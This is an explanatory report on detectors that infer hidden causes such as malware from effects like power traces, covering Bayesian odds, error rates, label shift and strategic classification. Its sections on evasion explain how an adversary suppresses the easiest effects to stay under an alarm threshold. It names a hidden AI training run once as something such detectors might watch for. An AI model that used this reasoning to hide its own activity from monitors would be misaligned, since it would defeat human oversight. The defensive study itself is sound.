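# How detectors that infer hidden causes from their effects are evaded, and how they can be defended

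## Detecting a cause from its effects

Anticausal prediction means inferring a cause from its effects. Many machine-learning detectors work this way. They never observe malware, a network fault or a hidden AI training run directly, but estimate how likely it is to be present from the traces such a thing leaves. Adversarial machine learning, the branch of computer security that studies attacks on learning systems, deals with what happens when someone tampers with those traces.

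Clark, Ransford and colleagues (2013), in *WattsUpDoc*, looked for malware on a pharmaceutical compounder, a machine that mixes liquids for intravenous feeding. It ran an embedded version of Windows XP, and its manufacturer advised owners against installing software updates or the usual protections. The researchers therefore measured its power draw at the wall outlet, using a small resistor to sample it 250,000 times a second while the compounder idled, mixed, flushed its tubes or ran malware. They did the same with a substation computer, which controls industrial equipment. When idle, that computer drew constant power apart from some noise. After it was infected with Ramnit, a widespread virus, its power draw periodically rose above the normal range.

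The team cut the recordings into five-second pieces, computed each piece's mean, variance, maximum and energy in several frequency bands, and trained standard classifiers on these numbers to separate clean pieces from infected ones. When the training data covered all the malware in the test, the classifiers labelled about 94% of pieces correctly on the compounder and 99.5% on the substation computer. When they left some malware programs out of training and tested on those, accuracy fell to 88.5% and 84.9%, respectively.

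Here the hidden cause, C, is a running malicious program. The effects, E, are the numbers computed from the power trace. The detector is the classifier that uses E to infer whether C is present.

Engineers are still developing the method. *AdvScan* (2026) lists program identification and malware detection among the tasks that power signatures have made possible. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes learning only the power traces of legitimate devices and flagging any deviation as possible injected code or tampered firmware.

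### The causal graph

The causal graph has one arrow, from the cause C to the effect E. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) writes this arrow as a function, E = φ(C, N), where φ is the mechanism that turns the cause into the effect and N is noise independent of C. The mechanism and the noise together determine P(E | C), the probability of each possible effect given the state of the cause.

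Malware affects a computer's power trace because a processor draws extra current when it executes extra instructions. *Potentia est Scientia* (Clark, Ransford and Fu, 2012) explains that the trace has become easier to read because modern computers draw power in close proportion to their workload and use less at idle, which leaves less noise to obscure activity. The trace can also show what the malware is doing. *DeepPower* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2020) recorded the power trace of a network camera while the Mirai malware infected it, and found distinct waveforms for the login attempts, the preparation of the environment and the file download.

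Power measurements also contain noise from normal activity. In *Towards Malware Detection via CPU Power Consumption*, Bridges, Hernández Jiménez and colleagues (2018) measured the processor's power consumption in an ordinary Windows desktop and saw spikes even when the machine was idle, which they traced to Microsoft's background services. A compounder's normal traces vary little because it repeats a few tasks, whereas a desktop PC does many things at once. To deal with this, the Oak Ridge team ran the same three scripted tasks before and after infection.

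The detector receives the effects, E, and computes P(C | E), the probability of the cause, C, given those effects. This is anticausal prediction. Causal prediction runs from cause to effect. For example, a program that uses a DNA sequence to predict how a cell will splice a gene starts with the cause and imitates the mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues call anticausal prediction ubiquitous and give the example of recognizing handwritten digits, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image and the software infers the intention from it. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) goes further and states that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal.

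The probability of an effect given its cause, P(E | C), differs from the probability of the cause given the effect, P(C | E). *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (2016) uses rain as C and a wet street as E. Rain almost always wets the street, so P(E | C) is close to one. P(C | E) also depends on how often it rains and on what else wets the street.

Signature matching, the traditional method of antivirus software, compares a file with a stored pattern from a known malicious program and raises an alarm if they match, without inferring a cause from its effects. It seldom flags innocent files, but it misses any program whose pattern is not yet in the database. Bridges and colleagues note that polymorphic malware regularly rewrites parts of itself so that its code looks different but does the same thing. The power monitor may detect such a program because the rewritten code still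 has to run.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule turns the probability that the mechanism supplies into the one the detector needs:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

The same rule holds for the absence of the cause, not-C. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), which is awkward to estimate, and leaves a statement about odds:

P(C | E) / P(not-C | E) = [P(C) / P(not-C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)]

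The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that malware is present after the detector has measured the effect. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before any measurement. If one machine in a thousand carries malware, the prior odds are 1 to 999. The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the effect appears with and without malware. A ratio of 5 means the effect is five times as common on infected machines as on clean ones. A ratio of 1 means the effect doesn't help tell infected machines from clean ones, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the machine is clean.

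With several effects E₁ to Eₙ, each contributes its own ratio, provided that they are independent once the state of C is fixed (both when C is present and when it is absent):

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ, where LRᵢ = P(Eᵢ | C) / P(Eᵢ | not-C)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so taking logarithms on both sides gives

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

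Each effect adds points to a score or subtracts them, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Ten weak effects can together push the total past the threshold even if none of them could alone. Someone trying to keep the total under the threshold can lower it by changing whichever effects are easiest to change.

The independence condition often fails in practice. The features in *WattsUpDoc* include the mean, variance and root mean square of the power signal. The root mean square follows from the other two, because its square equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Multiplying a likelihood ratio for each feature would therefore count some of the evidence twice. The Oak Ridge detector counted one vote for each feature that lay more than one standard deviation from its clean average. In the published results, variance, skewness and kurtosis have identical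 scores in every run, so their three votes are always the same. Unlike a plain sum, a classifier that learns its weights from examples can allow for this overlap.

### Measuring the errors

The detection rate is the share of true cases that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Anyone judging a detector needs both, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

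Published studies often report other measures, which can make a detector look better than it is. For unfamiliar malware on the compounder, Clark and colleagues report 88.5% accuracy (the share of all samples labelled correctly), 93.5% precision (the share of alarms that are true) and 92.1% recall (another name for the detection rate). These figures are consistent only if about four fifths of the test samples came from infected runs, which implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 26%. (The published figures are averages over ten random splits, so this is approximate.) Precision was high because so few of the test samples were clean. A clean compounder, judged every five seconds, would set off about 190 alarms an hour unless the software pooled its verdicts. The researchers meant the system mainly as an offline tool for gathering evidence of infection, which is a reasonable use for a detector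 of this quality.

The odds form shows why rarity matters so much. In one of their two experiments, Bridges and colleagues trained classifiers on clean runs and on four rootkits (malware that gains administrator privileges and hides itself), then tested them on a fifth. Over all five rounds, most versions detected all 15 infected runs and wrongly flagged 3 of the 15 clean ones. The detection rate was therefore 100% and the false-alarm rate 20%, which gives an alarm a likelihood ratio of 5. In this test, where half the runs were infected, only 3 of the 18 alarms were false. If one run in a thousand were infected, the posterior odds after an alarm would be 5 to 999, and about 199 alarms in 200 would be false. Security researchers call this the base-rate fallacy.

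The team's other detector, which learned only from ten clean runs, made no mistakes on 15 infected and 5 clean runs. But with only five clean runs, even a detector with a 40% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms about one time in thirteen.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more true cases but flags more innocent ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under this curve, AUROC, summarizes the trade-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those with too many false alarms for any operator to tolerate, so a detector with a high AUROC may still miss most true cases at a false-alarm rate of, say, one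 in a thousand.

### Observation and intervention

Everything so far assumes that the effects arise from the cause plus noise. An intervention, which sets a variable directly regardless of its usual causes, breaks that assumption. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with umbrellas. Open umbrellas suggest that it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain.

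In the graph, an intervention that fixes E at a chosen value cuts the arrow from C to E. The value then depends on whoever set it and no longer carries information about C. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a variable set by hand:

P(C | do(E = e)) = P(C)

Observing that E has the value e would change the odds of C, but setting E to e leaves them at the prior. Schölkopf and colleagues call setting E in this way a hard intervention. A soft intervention keeps the arrow from C to E but changes the mechanism or the noise, so that E still depends on C in a different way. Replacing a power reading with a constant would be a hard intervention, while malware that spreads its work thinly over the day performs a soft one.

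An attacker intervenes on the effect E, usually because the cause C is present, so P(E | C) no longer matches the detector's training data. The detector still applies the old likelihood ratios, and its verdicts can be wrong by any amount. The threat model in *WattsUpDoc* covers only malware not designed to evade power analysis, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded adversary who knew about the defence could build an attack to evade it. Their accuracy figures therefore apply to attackers who do not try to evade the monitor.

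### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

An attacker may attempt evasion, changing the effects so that the detector misses a cause that is present, or forgery, producing effects so that it reports a cause that is absent. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, uses "evasion" more broadly to mean altering a sample so that the model assigns it whatever class the attacker chooses, which includes forgery. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) instead separates integrity attacks, in which intrusions pass as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many misses and false alarms that the system becomes useless. Large-scale forgery can serve as an availability attack, since administrators who face constant false alarms may switch the detector off.

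Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the detector's internals, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, either a score or only the final verdict. Black-box access is often enough, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Many real attackers fall in between and know, for example, which features the detector uses but not how it weighs them. Secrecy helps less when the detector is on sale to everyone. Barreno and colleagues observe that an adversary with access to a public copy can test an intrusion against it in advance. Malware inside a hospital machine gets no such feedback from a monitor at the wall outlet, unless the malware's author has obtained a similar monitor.

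The third difference is access, meaning the place along the path from cause to verdict where the attacker can act:

- **The object.** The attacker rewrites the malicious program so that it behaves differently and really does draw power in another pattern. The program must still do its job afterwards, a constraint that disappears when researchers model the attack as a direct edit to the detector's input numbers.
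- **The sensor.** The attacker leaves the program's behaviour alone and corrupts the measurement. Bridges and colleagues point out that attackers have disabled or modified monitoring software after breaking into the machine it ran on, which is their reason for measuring power with separate hardware.
- **The channel.** The attacker alters honest readings on their way to the detector. Clark and colleagues imagine outlets that stream their data over a network to a central computer, and an arrangement of that kind needs protection for the stream as well as for the outlet.

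Poisoning, which corrupts the data a detector learns from, is outside the subject of this report. Evasion and forgery leave the trained detector unchanged and alter only its input. The power monitor could be attacked in either way. Its designers assume that a device arrives from the factory free of malware, so they can record its normal behaviour before any infection. If malware were already present, its activity would become part of the baseline.

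## Why these detectors work on new cases

When nobody tampers with the effects, a detector that infers a cause from them often works on cases that were not in its training data. This is because weak evidence from several effects adds up to strong evidence, the mechanism P(E | C) often stays the same when the cause becomes more or less common, and different versions of a cause share many of their effects.

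### Adding up weak effects

Suppose that 1% of machines carry malware and that a detector checks each machine for ten effects. Each effect appears on 80% of infected machines and 20% of clean ones, and the ten are independent given the state of C. The presence of an effect then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and its absence has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. A single effect is weak evidence, since it raises the probability of malware only from 1% to about 4%. But for a machine that shows eight of the effects and lacks two, the combined likelihood ratio is

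4⁸ × (1/4)² = 4⁶ = 4,096

The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 4,096 to 99, which is a probability of 97.6%.

Checking several effects also reduces errors. A detector that checks only one effect catches 80% of infected machines and flags 20% of clean ones. One that raises an alarm when at least seven of the ten effects are present catches 88% of infected machines and flags fewer than one in a thousand clean ones.

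The causal graph partly supports the independence assumption. If C has an arrow to each effect and nothing else links the effects, they are independent given C, as Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) made the same point, provided the effects have no other common cause. Real traces often break that condition. For instance, a Windows background service can raise both the mean and the maximum of a power signal whether or not malware is running.

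Extra effects help only to the extent that they carry information the others lack, so a detector that treats correlated effects as independent can be overconfident. Suppose the ten effects are really five pairs, and the two members of each pair always appear together. A machine with eight effects present and two absent then provides four pieces of evidence for malware and one against, so the likelihood ratio is 4⁴ × 1/4 = 4³ = 64. The posterior odds are 64 to 99, a probability of 39%. A detector that multiplied all ten ratios would still report 97.6%. Of 100 machines with this pattern, about 61 would be clean, whereas the detector's figure implies two or three. If the effects overlapped only partly, the correct probability would usually fall between 39% and 97.6%.

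### When the cause becomes rarer or commoner

When a detector moves from a place where 1% of machines carry malware to one where 0.1% do, the prior, P(C), changes. Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mechanism, P(E | C), is independent of the prior, meaning that neither contains information about the other and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. For example, a virus makes a processor do the same extra work whether it has infected one computer or a million. P(C | E) is less stable because it depends on both the mechanism and the prior.

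When only the prior changes, the old likelihood ratios still hold and the correction is simple:

new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

If the prior in the ten-effect example falls from 1% to 0.1%, the posterior odds of malware fall from 4,096:99 to 4,096:999, and the probability drops from 97.6% to 80.4%. The detector does not need retraining to account for this change.

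Researchers call this situation label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, but by January the model predicts it in 5% of patients. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the disease must have become more common. The true rate may exceed 5%, because the model was trained when pneumonia was rare and so underestimates its probability in ambiguous images.

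The new prior can be worked out from unlabelled data. A fixed detector responds only to the effects, so if P(E | C) is stable, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f are stable too. If a share p of the new cases are true cases, then

share flagged = d × p + f × (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

The seven-of-ten detector has a detection rate of 87.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.086%. If it flags 4.5% of the machines in a new building, about 5% of all the machines there are infected. Lipton and colleagues show that this way of estimating the infection rate works even with a biased or inaccurate detector, as long as its detection and false-alarm rates differ. The estimate gets noisier as the two rates approach each other.

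A common alternative rescales each case's probability using the current estimate of the prior, averages the results to get a better estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, point out that this procedure needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that 80% of the cases scored at 80% are true. Most classifiers are not calibrated, and many are overconfident. Their method starts with the cases on which the classifier is most confident and works down the list, updating the prior after each one. It consistently beat the older procedure on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

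None of these corrections helps if the mechanism changes. Butler and colleagues imagine a model for predicting sepsis that loses its accuracy at a second hospital. Reweighting the data achieves little because the second hospital's monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient. The investigators needed to recalibrate the measurements. Prevalence and mechanism can also change together. If a health service widens its screening for lung cancer, it finds more patients at an early stage, which changes both the number of diagnoses and the typical weight loss among diagnosed patients.

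The formula for p can't distinguish between these situations. If malware became harder to detect, the share of flagged machines would fall, and so would the formula's estimate of infections, even if just as many machines were infected.

Unlabelled readings can also help during training. Labelled examples of malware are scarce, but a monitor collects unlabelled readings all day. Extra unlabelled inputs contain no information about the mechanism in causal prediction, but they may be useful in anticausal prediction. For example, if the readings form two clusters, the boundary between infected and clean machines probably runs through the gap. Schölkopf and colleagues predicted this difference between causal and anticausal prediction and found support for it in results from three earlier studies.

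### Variants missing from the training data

"Malware" is a label for many different programs, and no training set contains them all. Kilbertus and colleagues describe the same situation in handwriting. The label 7 also covers sevens with a dash through the stem, even if the training data contain only plain ones. A classifier may still recognize the dashed 7 because it shares most of its strokes with the plain one.

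In the ten-effect example, suppose a new variant of the malware shares eight of the effects and shows the other two only as often as a clean machine does. The seven-of-ten detector still catches it about 61% of the time, compared with 88% for familiar malware.

The power monitors on the compounder and the substation computer also kept most of their accuracy on unfamiliar malware. New hardware may be harder to handle than new malware, because a different chip model can change how malware affects power use.

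### Inside and outside the training distribution

This reasoning has a limit. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish weak generalization, which is good performance on new data from the training distribution, from strong generalization, which is good performance on data outside that distribution's range. Weak generalization is a form of interpolation, because with enough examples the training data cover everything the distribution can produce. Strong generalization is extrapolation, and it requires a model that has captured the mechanism and not just imitated it on familiar inputs.

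They consider strong generalization plausible in causal prediction because they assume that natural mechanisms are continuous and apply to any input. They acknowledge that this is partly a matter of faith. They see no similar justification for expecting strong generalization in anticausal prediction, where the model must invert the mechanism. Even a well-behaved mechanism can have an unstable inverse, so that a tiny change in the effects produces an enormous change in the inferred cause.

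For example, a computer running two programs, A and B, might have two power sensors. The first reads A + B, the total power of the two programs in watts. The second is slightly more sensitive to B and reads A + 1.01 × B. If each program draws 1 watt, the sensors read 2.00 and 2.01. A small change in either program's power changes the readings only slightly, so the mechanism is stable. But recovering B from the readings requires subtracting the first from the second and dividing by 0.01, which multiplies any error by 100. If noise raises the second reading to 2.02, the calculation gives 2 watts for B and 0 for A.

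An inverse can also be hard to compute. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but cryptography relies on the difficulty of recovering them from their product.

Anticausal prediction works surprisingly often, given these difficulties. Kilbertus and colleagues offer several explanations. Some inverses are no harder to learn than the mechanism itself. A detector also usually needs to infer only a coarse property of the cause, such as which digit the writer meant, rather than the full state of the writer's brain. In the sensor example, the noise ruins the estimate of how A and B divide the power, but their estimated total is 2 watts both times. A detector that only checks whether the total exceeds 1.5 watts would give the same verdict.

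The paper's most important explanation is that many applications stay within the training distribution, where a flexible model with enough data can approximate even a complicated mapping from effects back to causes. For strong generalization, the paper recommends searching over candidate causes and checking each against a model of the mechanism. It argues from other people's experiments and doesn't measure how quickly detectors fail outside the training distribution. But it gives a reason to distrust a high score on test data from the same source as the training data when conditions are about to change.

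### Learning features that stay stable

Researchers have tried to make anticausal prediction more reliable by training on data from several environments, such as different hospitals. They want the model to learn features from the raw effects that keep the traces of the cause and drop those of the environment. Formally, this set of features, called a representation, should be independent of the environment given the cause C.

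An older approach predicts a target only from its causes, because their relationship to the target should be stable. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that this is useless when every input is an effect, since no inputs would remain. They assume that the mechanisms stay fixed and that only the distribution of a hidden common cause varies between environments. This hidden variable makes some features correlate with the label in one hospital, for example, but not in another.

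One method learns a stable predictor together with a set of unstable features, and penalizes dependence between the two given the label. In a new environment, it needs only a few labelled examples to learn a correction from the unstable features. Independence given the label is necessary for separating stable from unstable features correctly, but doesn't guarantee that the method will succeed.

*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) presents ACIA, a method for cases where the label and the environment both affect the observations. ACIA first learns features that retain both influences, then compresses them into a smaller set, with a penalty if the average features for a given label differ between environments. Behnam and Wang compared it with ten other methods on four datasets. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from hospitals with different staining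 procedures, ACIA identified tumours with 84.4% accuracy, against 65.5% for the best alternative. (One passage in the paper gives 87% for ACIA.) On handwritten digits whose colours varied with the environment, it scored 99.2% against 95.5%.

This comparison omits plain training on the pooled data, which is a serious gap. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) report in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that such training frequently beats methods that look for stable features on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the stable features usually can't be identified from the training environments and may predict poorly on their own. Some labelled examples from the new environment can help choose between candidate sets of features. But Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear regression, that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion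 to the gap between the candidates' errors.

These methods also depend on getting the causal graph right. Behnam and Wang argue in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) that if the features cause the label, enforcing the anticausal condition can discard the information that predicts the label. They propose inferring the structure from the data, which requires training environments that differ in enough ways.

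Changes in prevalence also cause difficulty for invariant risk minimization, a training method that looks for a single predictor that is optimal in every environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that the best P(C | E) depends on prevalence even when P(E | C) is stable. In the ten-effect example, the same evidence should give a probability of 97.6% in one building and 80.4% in another. An operator can avoid this problem by keeping the likelihood ratios fixed and correcting the prior separately.

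All this work assumes limits on how environments may differ, for example by allowing only a hidden common cause to vary. Differences in stains or patients between hospitals may fall within such limits, but an attacker has no reason to stay within them. As Jiang and Veitch note, for any given predictor, an adversary can construct an environment in which that predictor does badly.

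## Why the effects can change while the cause stays

An attacker can change the effects, E, without ending the hidden activity, C, because the causal graph has no arrow from E back to C. For example, deleting a malicious program's log entries does not stop the program. The detector computes P(C | E) from training data in which nobody had tampered with E, so its answer does not apply after tampering.

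### Removing evidence piece by piece

In the ten-effect example, a machine with eight effects present and two absent has a 97.6% probability of infection. Suppose the attacker suppresses two of the eight. Each of them used to multiply the odds by 4 and now divides them by 4, so the odds fall by a factor of 16 per effect. The combined likelihood ratio becomes

4⁶ × (1/4)⁴ = 4² = 16

The posterior odds are now 16 to 99, a probability of 13.9%. If the attacker suppresses a third effect, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the detector reports the prior of 1%, even though the machine has been infected the whole time.

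The detector that raises an alarm at seven effects out of ten does no better. If every infected machine stops showing two of its effects, only those that started with nine or ten still show at least seven, and the detection rate falls from 88% to 38%.

Adding up many effects protects against independent noise because no single effect decides the total and noise seldom pushes most of the effects in the same direction. An attacker can push them in the same direction deliberately. Since no single effect is decisive, the attacker can suppress whichever effects are easiest to suppress until the total is below the threshold. Adding innocent-looking evidence can also cancel malicious evidence.

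A defender who knows about the suppression can update the likelihood ratios. Suppose every infected machine has lost two of its effects at random. About 30% of infected machines started with eight effects and now show six, while 0.55% of clean machines show six by chance. The likelihood ratio for six effects therefore rises from 16 to about 55, and the probability of infection rises from 13.9% to 36%. The new probability is correct given the suppression, but it is still far below the 97.6% for a machine showing eight effects before suppression, because the defender can no longer use the missing effects as evidence.

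### Adapting to a known rule

Strategic classification is the study of how people change their features in response to a decision rule, and of how to design rules that allow for this. Its usual examples are lending, university admissions and hiring. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define a person's best response as the change a* that gives the largest benefit after subtracting its cost:

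a* = argmaxₐ [ f(x + a) − cost(a; x) ]

Here x is the person's current features and f is the score the rule assigns. For an attacker, x is the set of effects and f is the value of the resulting verdict.

When the score is a weighted sum, the response has a simple form. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, give feature j a weight wⱼ and a cost αⱼ per unit of change, and let β be the value of a favourable verdict. Each person who adapts changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, and can profitably move the score by at most

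S = β × maxⱼ (wⱼ / αⱼ)

People who fall short of the threshold by no more than S move just far enough to reach it. Everyone else stays put.

The same formula applies to an attacker who wants to lower a suspicion score. Suppose escaping detection is worth $1,000. One feature adds 2 points of suspicion per unit and costs $500 per unit to reduce, while another adds 1 point per unit and costs $100. The attacker changes only the second feature, despite its lower weight, and can lower the score by up to 10 points. If the defender raises the cost of reducing the second feature to $1,000 per unit, the attacker switches to the first and can lower the score by at most 4 points. Raising the cost of the second feature further would not reduce that limit.

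An institution that knows S can move its threshold by that amount. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, in their model, the verdicts are then the same as if nobody had adapted, because everyone who would have passed the old threshold honestly can reach the new one by adapting, and nobody else can. But many qualified people now have to go to the trouble of adapting to get a verdict that they used to get without it.

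Lowering the alarm threshold can't restore a malware detector's accuracy, because the owners of clean machines don't adapt as attackers do. If attackers can suppress two effects, lowering the threshold from seven effects to five restores the detection rate of 88% but raises the false-alarm rate from 0.086% to 3.3%, roughly a 38-fold increase.

### Gaming and improvement

Miller and colleagues separate gaming, which changes the prediction but not the true outcome, from improvement, which changes both. Early work on strategic classification treated every adaptation as gaming. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. An applicant who contributes more to impress the company is gaming if skill leads people to contribute, but improving if contributing builds skill. Skill and contributions would be correlated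 in either case, so past applications alone may not show which explanation is right.

Formally, the improvement that a rule f encourages is the average change in the truth. With C for the quantity of interest, this is

I(f) = E[C after people respond to f] − E[C before]

where E[ ] means the average over the population. Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. The second category therefore includes rules that make C worse.

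When a detector looks for something harmful, deterrence corresponds to improvement and evasion to gaming. A deterred attacker reduces or stops the hidden activity because that is the easiest way to avoid an alarm.

A stricter rule can sometimes lead people to improve instead of gaming it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a firm whose applicants can either game its rule or improve, and finds that a firm that anticipates their choice sets stricter thresholds, which encourage them to improve. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, with a single feature, when adaptation can bring real improvement, the most accurate threshold is stricter than the one for people who never adapt but less strict than the one for people who only game.

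Designing a rule that encourages improvement requires knowing what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that designing such a rule is at least as hard as causal discovery, the task of working out the arrows in a causal graph. Suppose a researcher knows which pairs of variables have a direct causal link, but not which way each arrow points. Observational data generally can't settle the directions. The researcher could work them out using a procedure that takes any target and any set of costs, and either returns a rule that encourages people to improve the target or reports that no such rule exists.

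Any procedure that reliably designs good incentives can also determine the direction of a causal link between X and Y. The researcher sets Y as the target and specifies that changing X takes no effort, while any other change takes too much effort to be worthwhile. If X causes Y, some change in X raises Y, so the procedure can return a rule that rewards that change. If Y causes X, changing X can't affect Y, so the procedure reports failure. Running the procedure once per link gives the direction of every link in the causal graph.

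The proof assumes that some change to a cause always raises its effect on average, which holds for a broad class of models. Miller and colleagues conclude that designers are unlikely to create good incentives without causal reasoning, not that good incentives are impossible.

Experiments can supply the missing knowledge. In *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) let an institution reward each of n features in turn and record how people respond and how outcomes change. Under suitable cost functions, n such deployments are enough to recover the full causal graph if the institution already knows which variables are directly linked.

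Ordinary retraining may also help. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) imagine a university that finds that applicants' later success correlates with the make of car their parents drive them in to the visit day. If its admissions formula rewards expensive cars, families will rent them, the correlation will weaken, and retraining will give cars less weight. If the formula rewards school grades, students will study more and do better at university, which confirms that grades matter. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, repeated retraining recovers each feature's true influence.

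This self-correction requires real changes to the cause and accurate feedback. For example, cheating on an exam raises a student's grade without improving their knowledge, so we learn nothing from it about whether the knowledge matters. Attackers who write malware usually fake the effects, and a defender gets no correct label for an infection that nobody discovers. If the defender retrained the detector on its own verdicts, the training data would label infected machines that evaded detection as clean.

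Even with good feedback, adaptation can make a rule harder to learn. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a class of rules can be learnable from a finite number of examples when nobody adapts but not when people do, even if the costs of adapting are very simple. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) shows that a condition that guarantees learnability under gaming does not guarantee it when people can improve. For weighted sums, the number of examples needed grows only roughly in proportion to the number of features in the model of Shrivastava and colleagues.

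### The cost of faking an effect

A rule that uses only an effect might seem certain to encourage gaming. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample with three variables, where A is a cause of C and E is an effect of C:

A := U_A

C := A + U_C

E := C + U_E

The noise terms U are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. For example, C could be an applicant's skill, A the amount of practice and E a test result. The employer uses the test result as the score and ignores practice. The applicant can change A by an amount a and E by an amount e, at a cost of

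½ × (K₁₁a² + 2K₁₂ae + K₂₂e²)

K₁₁ sets the cost of changing A alone, and K₂₂ the cost of changing E alone. K₁₂ describes how the two interact. If it is negative, raising A and E together costs less than the two separate costs combined. The matrix K is positive definite, so every change has a positive cost, and its determinant, K₁₁K₂₂ − K₁₂², is 1.

The applicant maximizes e minus the cost. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and e to zero gives two equations:

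K₁₁a + K₁₂e = 0

K₁₂a + K₂₂e = 1

The first equation gives a = −K₁₂e / K₁₁. Substituting this into the second gives e × (K₁₁K₂₂ − K₁₂²) / K₁₁ = 1. The expression in brackets is the determinant, which is 1, so e = K₁₁ and a = −K₁₂. Since C is A plus noise, C also changes by −K₁₂. The rule therefore raises C whenever K₁₂ is negative, even though it uses only an effect of C.

Three sets of costs lead to three different outcomes:

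| K₁₁ | K₁₂ | K₂₂ | Change in E | Change in C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 | +2 | +1 | The applicant practises more and becomes more skilled |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | The applicant only inflates the test result |
| 2 | +1 | 1 | +2 | −1 | The applicant inflates the result and practises less |

The rows differ only in the costs that involve A. The causal graph, the employer's rule and the cost of changing E alone are the same in every row. When a detector is for something harmful, the attacker wants a low E, so the signs reverse and a negative K₁₂ leads the attacker to reduce C as well.

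In this example, the applicant sets E directly, so practice helps only because it makes the test result easier to change. Yan and colleagues instead assume that people know the causal graph and count on the downstream effects of their actions. They use the same chain but let E = λC + U_E, where λ is the strength of the effect. Changing A by a then raises E by λa, in addition to any direct change e. If a² + e² has a fixed limit, people raise E the most by choosing a/e = λ. With λ = 0.1, about 1% of that total goes to changing A and the rest to faking E. With λ = 3, 90% goes to changing A, and C rises by about 95% of the maximum the limit allows.

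Yan and colleagues give the example of recommendation letters in PhD admissions. A letter is an effect of research ability, but applicants can't easily change their letters directly, so the most efficient way to get a better one may be to become a better researcher.

A detector's vulnerability depends on how much effort or money it takes to fake an effect, as well as on the direction of causation. Because the cause produces the effect and not the reverse, an evader can change the effect while the cause stays the same. Whether they do so depends on how that effort or expense compares with the benefit of escaping detection and with what they would lose by reducing the cause instead. For example, a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency on someone else's computer has to perform calculations, which draw power. Its owner can reduce the power draw by mining less, and will do so if hiding it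 would cost more than the lost income. An intruder who can easily edit a log file has no such incentive to reduce the activity it records.

These costs are hard to infer from ordinary data. Several earlier papers assumed that an action costs more if it raises a person's true quality more, and nothing if it leaves that quality unchanged. In Miller and colleagues' causal terms, this means faking has zero cost by definition. They prove that constructing such a cost function from data also requires solving the causal discovery problem. Researchers can instead measure the cost of evasion directly, as some have done for phishing detectors.

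### Using causes as inputs

Since attackers can change effects without changing C, an obvious proposal is to predict C from its causes instead. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) makes a theoretical case for this, using loans as its example. An applicant's income may influence repayment, while education may only correlate with repayment because both depend on social background, which the bank can't observe. If the bank rewards education, applicants may spend effort on it without becoming more likely to repay.

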